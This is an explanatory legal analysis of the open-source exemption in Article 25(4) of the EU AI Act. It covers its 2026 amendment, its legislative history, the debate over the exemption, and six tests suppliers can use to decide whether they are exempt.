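# The open-source exemption in Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act

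## What Article 25(4) requires and whom it exempts

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI, imposes few or no duties on most AI systems, and reserves its strictest product rules for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product regulated by the EU legislation in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs, systems that score exams, credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

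Most of the resulting obligations fall on the provider, which is whoever develops the system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the provider must, among other things, have a risk management system, record logs, control the quality of its data, ensure human oversight, register the system in an EU database and supply instructions for use. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure, and the provider must keep monitoring it after sale.

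Few providers build every part of what they sell. A company that offers recruitment software may access a large language model through a cloud service, adapt it with data from a specialist firm, and have the finished product call a search engine. Schnurr (2026) describes several such chains in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, written for the Brussels think tank CERRE. Upstream suppliers have information the provider needs, such as how they tested a component or when they plan to change it, and the provider often cannot find this out alone. In some chains, the provider does not even know who all its upstream suppliers are.

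Article 25 divides responsibility along these chains. Under paragraph 1, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Under paragraph 2, the original provider no longer has that role but must help the new provider, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Paragraph 3 makes a product manufacturer the provider when an AI safety component goes to market under the manufacturer's name. Paragraph 4 covers suppliers, meaning third parties whose work goes into a high-risk system while someone else remains its provider.

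### The written-agreement duty

The first sentence of paragraph 4 places the duty on both "the provider of a high-risk AI system and the third party that supplies" something for it, so the supplier has a legal obligation of its own. The supplied thing may be an AI system, an AI model, tools, services, components or processes, and it must be "used or integrated in a high-risk AI system". Because the text says "used or integrated", a testing service may count even if it leaves no code in the finished product. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law, which guide interpretation but are not binding. *Recital 88*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading because it mentions suppliers whose contributions serve model training, retraining, testing and evaluation, as well as integration into software.

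These parties must, "by written agreement, specify the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance". Strictly, the article only requires them to put the terms of the help in writing, whereas under recital 88 suppliers should also provide that help, by written agreement. The difference is small in practice, since a supplier that has signed such a contract is bound to perform it.

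The word "necessary" limits what a provider can ask for. Schnurr reads it as allowing a supplier to decline any request that does not serve a specific obligation the provider must meet for that system. He argues that the supplier must at least provide anything relevant to compliance that the provider cannot reasonably obtain itself. He would also let the provider ask for more when a component has more influence on the system's risks. This sliding scale is sensible, but it is his proposal and is not in the Act.

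Trade secrets set another limit. Article 25(5) protects intellectual property and confidential business information, but only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3. The equivalent wording for paragraph 4 is in recital 88, under which suppliers should help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets".

The help must be "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". The Act does not explain this phrase, but its natural meaning is that a supplier must meet the level competent practitioners already accept. It need not invent a new testing method, but it cannot use one that the field has abandoned. Harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would be an obvious way to judge this, but almost none exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated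 in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and a single published standard, on quality management.

The last element is the purpose, "to enable the provider of the high-risk AI system to fully comply" with the Act. It sets both a minimum and a maximum for what the agreement must cover. An agreement that leaves the provider unable to comply is insufficient even if both sides signed it willingly, and Schnurr infers from the mandatory wording that the parties cannot waive the duty. They can still decide how to carry it out, for instance through public documentation for general matters and a confidentiality agreement for sensitive ones.

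Article 25(4) is less clear about how far up the supply chain the duty reaches. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a high-risk system on one company's chatbot, which contains another company's language model. On a literal reading, the model's developer supplies something "used" in the high-risk system, so it must reach an agreement with a recruitment firm it may never have heard of. Schnurr recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the system in question. Those suppliers would then collect what they need from their own suppliers. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, an option that paragraph 2 offers but paragraph 4 does not. Recital 88 gives the narrower reading some support because it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider". A duty to contract with unknown firms is also hard to perform. However,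 paragraph 4 itself contains no such restriction. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, although Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

### The exemption

The second sentence of paragraph 4 exempts some suppliers from this requirement. It begins "This paragraph shall not apply", so the exemption covers only paragraph 4. A supplier that qualifies does not have to sign a written agreement with the provider, but the provider keeps all its other obligations under the Act.

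The exemption covers "third parties making accessible to the public" certain things, so a supplier must publish an item to qualify. A developer who posts a data-cleaning library in an open repository plainly meets this condition. A contractor who hands code to a single client does not seem to, even if the code has an open licence.

The exemption covers only third parties that publish "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different systems. Large language models are the standard example. Publishers of general-purpose AI models remain subject to the written-agreement duty whatever licence they choose.

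Finally, publication must be "under a free and open-source licence", which lets anyone freely access, use, modify and redistribute what is published. Being free of charge is not enough. Schnurr notes that many web services that an AI agent calls while it runs are free to use, but their operators typically do not offer them under an open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* restates the exemption and encourages voluntary documentation of open components.

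### What changed in 2026

The current wording of Article 25(4) dates from July 2026, when the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The 2024 version, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its *Article 25* page, applied to a third party that supplies "an AI system, tools, services, components, or processes". The amendment inserted "AI model" after "AI system" and left the wording of the exemption unchanged.

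| What the supplier provides | Written-agreement duty, 2024 | Written-agreement duty, 2026 | Exemption, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| AI model | Not listed | Listed | Not listed; general-purpose models expressly excluded |
| Tools | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Services | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Components | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Processes | Listed | Listed | Listed |

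The insertion probably changed little about the duty itself. Schnurr, writing while the amendment still awaited formal adoption, already counted models among the "components" of the 2024 text, and the Act's recital 97 describes AI models as essential components of AI systems. But the insertion makes the exemption less clear. When neither list mentioned models, a reader could treat them as components in both. Now the duty lists models separately from components, while the exemption still doesn't mention them. A developer who openly publishes a narrow model, such as one that only reads handwriting, has clearly supplied an "AI model" under the new wording, but has to ask whether it is still a "component" for the purposes of the exemption. The same question has applied to complete AI systems under an open licence since the original Act. None of the amendment's 47 recitals addresses either case.

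### What the exemption does not do

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official online version of the provision, opens with a short summary saying that providers and suppliers must agree on sharing information "except for open-source tools". The page warns that such summaries are not legally binding. The publisher of an openly licensed language model could easily misread this one and think itself exempt, but the exemption excludes general-purpose models in order to keep such publishers subject to the requirement.

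The exemption relieves suppliers of only one duty, so open-source developers can still have other obligations under the Act. A company that markets its own open-source recruitment system, for example, is the provider of a high-risk system and has all of a provider's obligations.

Two other provisions favour open-source developers, but they differ from the exemption in what they cover. Article 2(12) concerns whole AI systems. It excludes "AI systems released under free and open-source licences" from the Act unless they are placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or fall under the Act's prohibitions (Article 5) or transparency rules (Article 50). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this rule survived the amendment. The exemption in Article 25(4) concerns an open-source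 part inside a high-risk system that is fully subject to the Act.

Article 53(2) concerns general-purpose AI models, which the exemption in Article 25(4) excludes. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the models. Article 53(2) lifts both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numerical values that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. Models that pose systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, do not qualify. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, accordingly describes the exemptions for open models as full or partial.

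Under Article 53(2), the developer of an open language model may owe no documentation to downstream companies in general. If one of those companies builds a high-risk system on the model, Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement with the developer, at least where the two have a contractual relationship and arguably even where they do not.

### When the duty applies, and what guidance exists

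The 2026 amendment postponed the application of Article 25. The written-agreement duty, and with it the exemption, will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to systems that are high-risk because of a sensitive use in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product legislation in Annex I. If a provider lawfully placed one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off date in Article 111(2), it may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

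Article 25 no longer applies to AI in machines, because the amendment moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, where only a handful of the Act's articles apply. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the machinery rules. The provisions it has to carry over include the technical requirements for high-risk systems, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting, but not Article 25. For other regulated products, the Commission is to specify by 2 August 2027 where equivalent sectoral rules justify limiting certain obligations, and those in Article 25 are among the ones that could be limited.

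The Commission has been slow to issue guidance on Article 25(4), and no draft appears to have been published by early December 2026. A Commission consultation that ran until 18 July 2025 included questions on obligations across the value chain, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Consultation on High-Risk AI Systems*. In December 2025 the Commission promised guidelines on value-chain responsibilities for 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave providers' obligations to later documents. In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) still described the value-chain guidelines as under development at the AI Office, the part of the Commission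 that oversees the Act.

The AI Office may also recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and suppliers, but it does not have to. It would have to publish any such terms free of charge. Schnurr still treated them as a possibility in June 2026, and there has been no sign of a draft since. Companies looking for a template may find the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), but those clauses are for public authorities that buy AI systems and are not the model terms envisaged in Article 25(4). They are a working document, and the Commission states that they do not represent its official position.

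## Why the exemption was written and how it has been contested

The European Commission's original proposal for the Act, published in April 2021, had no exemption for open-source suppliers because it imposed no binding duty on suppliers. Its Article 28 dealt with distributors, importers and others who become providers themselves. It mentioned suppliers of software, pre-trained models and data only in a recital, under which they should cooperate with providers "as appropriate".

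In its position of December 2022, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, defined general-purpose AI systems broadly enough to include those released as open-source software. If such a system could serve a high-risk use, its provider, whether the system was open-source or not, would have had to meet adapted versions of the high-risk requirements and give information to companies that built on it, unless the provider ruled out all high-risk uses in the instructions. Suppliers of ordinary tools and components still had no binding duty.

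### Parliament's text and the 2024 compromise

The written-agreement duty came from the European Parliament, which adopted its position in June 2023. Parliament put the duty in Article 28(2a) and tried to protect open-source suppliers through a much wider rule, Article 2(5e). That rule exempted free and open-source AI components from the whole Act, except to the extent that a provider marketed them or put them into service as part of a high-risk system or a system covered by the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules.

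Because of that exception, the protection of Article 2(5e) seemed not to cover components that end up in high-risk systems, the only components to which the written-agreement duty applies. Although Recital 12c stated that developers of open components should not have to meet value-chain requirements, in particular towards a provider that had used their work, a recital cannot override an article.

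Parliament gave no such protection to foundation models, its term for large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It excluded them from Article 2(5e) and required their developers to document them for downstream companies, whatever the licence. If a company built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, the model's developer would also have had the duty to cooperate that Article 25(2) now places on original providers, as Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) recall in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung.

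Parliament and Council reached a deal in December 2023, and the compromise text followed in January 2024. Castro reproduces the relevant passages in *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*. The negotiators moved the exemption into the same paragraph as the written-agreement duty, which removed the conflict between article and recital. They excluded "general-purpose AI models", the new name for roughly what Parliament had called foundation models, from the exemption. They also dropped Parliament's cooperation duty for model developers. According to Hacker and colleagues, this happened when the negotiators gave these models their own chapter without including an equivalent duty.

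Later editing changed the January text's "free and open licence" to "free and open-source licence" in the final Act, which makes it harder to argue that a licence barring commercial use qualifies. The January text also helps answer whether a narrow AI model still counts as a "component", a question the 2026 amendment has made harder. One of its recitals, now recital 103, describes free and open-source AI components as software and data "including models". The drafters evidently regarded models as components, and so had to name general-purpose models to exclude them.

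### What open-source organisations asked for

Open-source organisations campaigned during these negotiations. In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They welcomed Parliament's approach but asked for a clear definition of AI components, and for confirmation that collaborating on such components and posting them in public repositories would not bring developers under the Act. They also wanted room for researchers to test systems in real-world conditions, a say in the AI Office's work for the open-source community, and lighter rules for foundation models that took account of open development.

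The organisations obtained much of this. Recital 103 describes AI components, although the Act's list of legal definitions does not include them. Publishing a component in a repository does not by itself count as monetising it, but the Act lacks the broader statement the organisations wanted, that doing so creates no obligations. Developers of open general-purpose models received partial relief under Article 53(2). The organisations did not get what they wanted on testing, because the Act's research exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

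### The arguments for the exemption and against it

Recital 89, in the European Commission's online version, contains the rule but no argument for it. The Act's general case for openness, in recital 102, is that openly licensed software, data and models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The more practical arguments are based on how open-source developers work.

A maintainer publishes a library once, on the same terms for everyone, and usually does not know who downloads it. Without the exemption, a volunteer would have to negotiate with every provider that uses the library in a high-risk system, which would be impossible. The written-agreement duty also binds providers, so a provider that could not get a maintainer to reply would break the law by using the library, and would probably replace it with a commercial product.

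This argument works less well for large companies. Google released TensorFlow and Meta developed PyTorch, two widely used open-source toolkits for building and training models, and both companies have plenty of lawyers. Still, even Google cannot negotiate with every user of a free download, and many projects mix the work of employees and volunteers, so a limit based on company size would be hard to apply. Hacker and colleagues propose such a limit for the exemption in Article 53(2), which they would reserve for small and medium-sized enterprises. It is more workable there because a general-purpose model usually has one identifiable developer. The Act instead withholds its open-source exceptions from components that developers monetise. Castro points out that paid technical support or targeted advertising is enough to lose the benefit.

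Supporters can also argue that open publication already gives providers much of what an agreement would. This is largely true of conventional software, because anyone can read, run and change the code, but much less true of a trained component. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that detects faces in video, a provider that builds the model into a high-risk system still needs to know whether the training data suited the purpose and whether anyone examined it for bias. The weights don't reveal this, and the developer's test results may also be private.

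In the recital on open general-purpose models, the legislators accepted that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. Developers of such models must therefore still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Developers of narrow models have no comparable duty. A provider can test a narrow model on its own data and reject it if the results are poor. The case for the exemption is weakest on training data, because testing will reveal many errors and biases in the output but cannot establish where the training data came from or how the developer selected it.

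Another argument is that legal duties could deter people from publishing at all. Nobody can measure this effect until the written-agreement duty applies. But without the exemption, volunteers might have had fewer ways to avoid that duty than companies. Schnurr proposes that suppliers avoid it by ruling out high-risk use in their terms. A commercial supplier could easily do this, but an open-source developer could not, because a licence that forbids certain uses no longer lets everyone use the software freely.

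The exemption mainly burdens the provider, whose own obligations stay the same. This seems fair in most cases, because the provider chose the component, paid nothing for it and earns money from the finished system. It is harder on a start-up that chose open components because it could not afford anything else. Hacker and colleagues held 15 interviews and a workshop in autumn 2025, and participants repeatedly complained that they had no effective legal means of getting compliance information, particularly about open-source models. The researchers selected participants for their range of perspectives, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

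Recital 89 offers providers a little help by saying that developers of open tools and components "should be encouraged" to adopt common documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets. A model card is a short document on what a model is for, how well it performed in tests and where it fails. A data sheet describes a dataset's contents and how they were collected. Castro objects that the Act does not explain what this encouragement should involve.

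Hacker and colleagues would turn part of this encouragement into a condition. Under their wording for Article 25(4), a supplier would be exempt only if it published information on how to use the component. Most serious projects already do this, so the condition would add little work. It would also help providers little, because instructions for use need not mention training data. A stricter condition would help them more, but a hobbyist who failed to meet it would owe written agreements to providers they don't know.

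### Why general-purpose models are excluded

Neither Parliament nor the Council proposed to exempt openly licensed general-purpose models from their value-chain duties. The main reason, given in recital 101, is that a single general-purpose model can be the basis for many downstream systems, so the companies that build those systems need to understand it. Another reason is the missing information about training data, which matters more when many systems depend on one model. A further recital, on the most capable models, adds that compliance measures may be harder to implement after a developer has released a model openly.

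These are good reasons to want more information from the developers, but they do not answer the objection that a developer cannot negotiate with unknown users. A non-profit group that releases a small language model knows as little about who downloads it as the maintainer of a library does, yet only the maintainer is exempt. Castro sees no reason for the law to favour or penalise open-source business models, and thinks a company that develops an open model on its own can comply as it would for a closed one. He worries about projects that depend on scattered individual contributors with no company behind them. He expects the Act's complexity to make it harder for them to bring open-source AI to the EU.

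Hacker and colleagues criticise the rule from the opposite side. They accept that the written-agreement duty should cover general-purpose models, but consider the duty too weak to help small providers. In their view, Article 25(4) requires the parties to sign an agreement but does not require the supplier to cooperate in substance. A large developer can refuse to sign, withhold documentation or insist on restrictive terms, and a small company would have to sue the developer, often abroad.

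This reading is a little too pessimistic about the text. The agreement must specify what the provider needs to "fully comply", so an empty one would itself breach the Act. But the reading is right about a developer that signs a proper agreement and then fails to deliver. The provider has a claim for breach of contract, but it is doubtful that an authority could punish the failure under Article 25(4).

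### How the 2026 amendment came about

The European Commission proposed no change to Article 25 in its Digital Omnibus on AI of November 2025. The Council also left the article unchanged in its negotiating position, which it adopted on 13 March 2026, according to EPRS (2026), Parliament's research service.

The initiative came from Parliament, and the idea probably came from the Bertelsmann study. Hacker and colleagues had recommended extending the cooperation duty in paragraph 2 to developers of general-purpose models, unless they expressly prohibited high-risk use. They had also recommended making breaches of paragraphs 2 to 4 punishable. On 12 March, Bertuzzi reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed on both changes (*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, 2026). Two committees approved the wider package on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions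 (Agence Europe, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*). The plenary approved it later that month by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

The 8 May version of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the negotiators' working table, sets the institutions' texts side by side. Parliament wanted developers whose general-purpose models are integrated into high-risk systems to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give reasonable access for testing. The last two items match the study's recommendations almost word for word.

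This would have been a large change for open-source developers. Parliament put the new duty in paragraph 2, which the exemption does not cover, and made no exception for open licences. The developer of an openly licensed language model would have owed this help directly under the Act, even without a contract. The opt-out in paragraph 2 refers only to an "AI system", and Parliament did not extend it to models.

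The industry view on record comes from the German AI Association (KIBV), which also supported the Bertelsmann study. In its March 2026 position paper, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, KIBV asked legislators to prevent larger companies from using contracts to push compliance obligations onto smaller providers that lack the capacity and control to carry them out. Parliament's 2023 position included a rule against unfair terms imposed on small companies that would have partly addressed this, but negotiators dropped it from the original Act, and the 2026 amendment did not restore it.

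Parliament and Council agreed on the package on 7 May. The agreement kept Parliament's list of what cooperation includes, in slightly softer words, but only for the initial providers of AI systems, and removed the developers of general-purpose models from paragraph 2. In the table, the words "AI model" in paragraph 4 appear only in the column for the final agreement, so the negotiators presumably added them in exchange for the duty Parliament gave up. The adopted act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of 8 July, has the same wording.

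Parliament had more success with penalties, since the deal made breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 punishable by fines. However, Parliament's text covered "third parties", while the agreed version in the European Parliament and Council table refers to "providers and operators". The Act's definition of an operator does not include a company that only supplies a component, so the change may have shielded some suppliers from these fines, though not developers of general-purpose models, who count as providers. According to a note in the table, the Commission was to draft a recital on this point, but no recital in the adopted act explains the changes to Article 25.

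Civil-society groups hardly discussed these changes. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), published in June, the digital-rights network EDRi and eight other organisations urged Parliament to reject the whole package, arguing that it weakened the Act. They did not discuss Article 25, one of the few places where the package made the Act stricter. They also complained that the Commission had reopened the Act without a robust impact assessment. That criticism applies especially to Article 25, because the Commission had not proposed to change it.

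## How a supplier can tell whether it is exempt

A supplier has to pass six tests to rely on the exemption. Five come from Article 25(4), and the sixth, on monetisation, comes only from a recital.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published in July, give the most detailed help with several of these tests. They interpret Article 53(2), on open general-purpose models, rather than Article 25(4). They are not binding either, and the European Commission (2025) accepts that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But both articles use the phrase "free and open-source licence", and a court would need a good reason to interpret it differently in each.

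### Test 1: is the supplier a third party?

Article 25(4) exempts "third parties", so the provider of the high-risk system cannot use the exemption for its own work. A developer whose library extracts text from PDF files is a third party when a recruitment firm builds the library into its CV-screening product.

A developer who openly publishes a complete program for ranking job applicants, which is a high-risk use, is less clearly exempt. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a system's intended purpose depends on what its developer writes in the instructions and promotional material, which would presumably include the project's web page. If the developer publishes the program as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge, it is probably the provider of a high-risk system. The open licence does not help, because the Act's general exclusion for open-source systems does not cover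 those marketed as high-risk, as the law firm Freshfields notes. A hobbyist has a stronger claim to exemption, since placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity. If a firm then sells the hobbyist's program under its own name, the firm would be the provider.

A company can also have several roles at once and must then meet the obligations of each, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. For example, it can be the provider of its own recruitment product and an exempt supplier of a library it publishes separately.

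### Test 2: is the item accessible to the public?

A library in an open repository is clearly accessible to the public. The case is less clear for a download page that asks users to identify themselves. For general-purpose models, the European Commission accepts user verification as a safety measure if it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. By that standard, an identity check is compatible with public access, but an application form that lets the developer choose its users is not.

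A supplier needs to assess custom work separately from the public software it is based on. For example, if a bank pays a maintainer to adapt a public library and the maintainer delivers the new version privately, the exemption covers the original library but not the adaptation.

### Test 3: is it a tool, service, process or component?

A script that removes duplicate records from training data is a tool on any reading. The doubts concern narrow models and complete AI systems.

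The publisher of an openly licensed model that only reads handwriting is very probably exempt. The exemption covers components "other than general-purpose AI models", and these words would be pointless if no model were a component. Recital 103 also counts models among components. The 2026 amendment casts some doubt on this reading because it lists AI models separately from components, and EU courts tend to read exceptions narrowly. But nothing suggests that the legislators meant to withdraw the exemption from narrow models when they amended the duty.

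It is less clear whether the exemption covers complete AI systems, such as an open-source system that transcribes interviews within a recruitment product. The exemption does not list AI systems, and recital 103 describes components as belonging to an AI system, which suggests that a whole system is not a component. But the Act sometimes treats a whole system as one. A recital of the 2026 amendment mentions "an AI system that is a component of a product". A transcription program is also a tool in the ordinary sense of the word.

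The publisher of the transcription program probably has a better argument under Article 2(12), which generally takes openly licensed AI systems out of the Act. If the Act does not apply to the program, its publisher should not owe anyone an agreement under the Act. A sceptic could answer that the program is now part of a high-risk system, to which the Act does apply. The publisher of an open-source chatbot cannot use this argument, because the Act still applies to systems subject to its transparency rules, such as chatbots.

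### Test 4: is it a general-purpose AI model?

The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), depends on "significant generality". This is hard to check, so the European Commission uses an indicative criterion. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation.

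A model's capabilities matter more than the amount of computation used to train it. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations on a broad range of internet text is very likely general-purpose, but one trained with the same amount of computation only to transcribe speech is not. A model below the computation threshold can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

It can be unclear whether a supplier that adapts someone else's model is exempt. Suppose a developer takes an open language model that required 3 × 10²⁴ operations, trains it further on legal texts with 10²¹ operations, and publishes the result. The Commission's indicative criterion treats the developer as the provider of a new model only if the further training used more than a third of the original computation, here 10²⁴ operations. The developer used far less, so it does not take on the obligations of a model provider.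 But the exemption in Article 25(4) excludes general-purpose models, whoever publishes them. The developer is therefore not exempt if the legal version can still do many other things, but this exclusion does not apply if the model can now do only one task competently.

### Test 5: is the licence free and open-source?

Under recital 102, which DATUREX reproduces, users must be able to "run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve" the software, data or model. The licence may require them to credit the original developer and to keep identical or comparable terms if they pass the work on. For general-purpose models, the European Commission disqualifies a licence that withholds any of the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model.

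Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 clearly qualify as free and open-source, since they require little more than credit. Copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License also qualify. They require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same terms, which recital 102 expressly allows. Licences do not qualify if they limit use to non-commercial or research purposes, or require extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users.

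It is unclear whether a component qualifies for the exemption if its licence forbids particular uses. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, does not accept such licences. The Commission says that a licence must generally permit use for any purpose, but may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A ban on mass surveillance might meet these conditions, but a ban on use by competitors would not. The Commission wrote this for general-purpose models, which people can misuse in many more ways than a data-cleaning library, so the publisher of an ordinary component cannot assume that the same restrictions would be allowed.

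### Test 6: is the item monetised?

The exemption does not mention money, but under recital 103, components that are "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the Act's open-source exceptions. It would be risky for a supplier to argue that a recital cannot add a condition to an article, because recital 103 applies "for the purposes of this Regulation" and the Commission already relies on it in its guidelines.

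A maintainer who publishes a library and earns nothing from it clearly qualifies. It is doubtful whether a maintainer who sells optional support does, because recital 103 counts technical support as monetisation without distinguishing between optional and required support, whereas the guidelines make that distinction.

| Arrangement | Recital 103, read literally | 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Optional paid support | Monetised | Not monetised |
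| Support that users must buy to get access | Monetised | Monetised |
| Paid hosted version, with a free download also available | Probably monetised | Not monetised |
| Paid hosted version only | Monetised | Monetised |
| Free for academics, paid for companies | Monetised | Monetised |
| Sale between two microenterprises | Not monetised | Not monetised |

The guidelines' approach is more sensible, since many open-source projects need the income from optional services. But a supplier that follows it relies on a lenient reading of a stricter text. Even if a free download stays exempt, a provider that pays for the hosted version is buying a commercial service, which the exemption should not cover.

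The guidelines do not address a common variant of dual licensing, in which a company offers its code to everyone under a copyleft licence and sells a separate licence to customers who do not want to share their own changes. The open version probably keeps the exemption, because other businesses can still use it commercially for free. But a customer that buys the separate licence does not receive the code under an open-source licence, so the supplier owes that customer a written agreement.

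Because of the exception for microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, a supplier's exemption can depend on who the buyer is. A five-person firm that charges for an openly licensed component can still be exempt if the buyer is another five-person firm, but not if the buyer is a bank.

Personal data can also count as payment. Recital 103 allows suppliers to use it only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, and the guidelines narrow this to improving security. A supplier whose download form collects email addresses for marketing is not exempt under either.

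### The hardest case: an open general-purpose model

A company might publish a mid-sized language model under the Apache 2.0 licence, free of charge, with its weights and a description of its architecture and use. If the model poses no systemic risk, Article 53(2) frees the company from preparing documentation for downstream businesses, but Article 25(4) still seems to require a written agreement with every provider that uses the model in a high-risk system.

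The argument that Article 53(2) prevails over Article 25(4) as the more specific rule is weak, because the relief for open models covers a fixed list of duties. The European Commission lists only the two documentation duties and the duty of developers outside the EU to appoint a representative, not Article 25(4).

On a literal reading, the company must reach an agreement with each provider. The exclusion of general-purpose models from the exemption supports this reading. The exclusion affects only openly licensed models, since closed models could not qualify for the exemption anyway, so it would have no effect if publishers of open models never had a duty under Article 25(4). But the company cannot sign a contract with someone who downloads its weights anonymously.

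Article 25(4) could be read more narrowly, so that a company that posts model weights publicly does not "supply" the providers that download them. Article 3(10) suggests otherwise, because it defines making a model available on the market as its "supply" in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include uploading it to a public repository for the first time. However, this is supply to the market as a whole, whereas Article 25(4) concerns two parties who can sign an agreement. The definition of a downstream provider in Article 3(68) also supports the narrower reading, because it refers to a model that another entity provides "based on contractual relations". A lawyer could reply that accepting an open licence creates a contract. Volunteers who publish a model outside any commercial activity have a stronger case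 that they are not suppliers, since even the broad definition of supply does not cover them.

Schnurr's proposal to limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract would solve most of the problem, and the exclusion would still have an effect. If the company sold a recruitment firm optional support for the firm's high-risk product, the two would have a contract about that product, and the company could not use its open licence to avoid the duty.

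The company could also publish standard terms that set out what information and help it gives to providers of high-risk systems, and any provider could accept them in writing. The model's licence would stay open as long as nobody had to accept the terms to use the model. But standard terms cannot cover every question, such as how well the model handles Portuguese CVs, so they may not be enough for the provider to "fully comply".

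The most reasonable reading limits the duty to direct contracts, although it has little support in the text. Until the Commission or a court settles the matter, a business that publishes general-purpose models would be wise to make a standing offer as well, because it costs little.

### Can a supplier rule out high-risk use?

Article 25(2) lets an original provider avoid the duty to cooperate by ruling out high-risk use. Schnurr points out that Article 25(4) has no such waiver. He proposes a declaration for suppliers, but it would not protect a supplier that had a contract concerning the high-risk system and knew of and accepted the high-risk use, for instance because it had marketed its product for that use.

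The same product, built the same way, can fall under either paragraph. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants. If this counts as changing the chat system's purpose, paragraph 2 applies and the chat system's developer can rely on a declaration. If it counts as building a new system that includes the chat system, paragraph 4 applies and the declaration has no clear legal effect.

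An open-source supplier might consider banning high-risk use in its licence. For an ordinary component, this would probably be self-defeating. The supplier would risk losing its open-source status, and with it the exemption, and Article 25(4) does not excuse suppliers because they ban high-risk use. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, but a developer that bans high-risk use of its model could lose its relief under Article 53(2). The Commission's allowance for safety-related restrictions is unlikely to cover a blanket ban. High-risk uses include many that the Act permits and regulates, such as medical devices and exam scoring, and a ban intended to avoid paperwork is not proportionate to any danger.

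A notice in the documentation is safer. The supplier can state there that it did not design or test the component for high-risk systems, and leave the licence unchanged. This does not restrict anyone's rights, so the component remains open-source. The notice would not remove a duty under Article 25(4), but under Schnurr's approach it would be evidence that the supplier had not agreed to high-risk use.

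### What a wrong answer can cost

A supplier that wrongly thinks it is bound wastes time on unnecessary agreements, but wrongly thinking it is exempt can lead to a fine once the duty applies. Under the new Article 99(4)(da), the maximum fine for breaching Article 25(4) is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, as INNOQ's *Article 99* summarises. The 2026 amendment extends this rule to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

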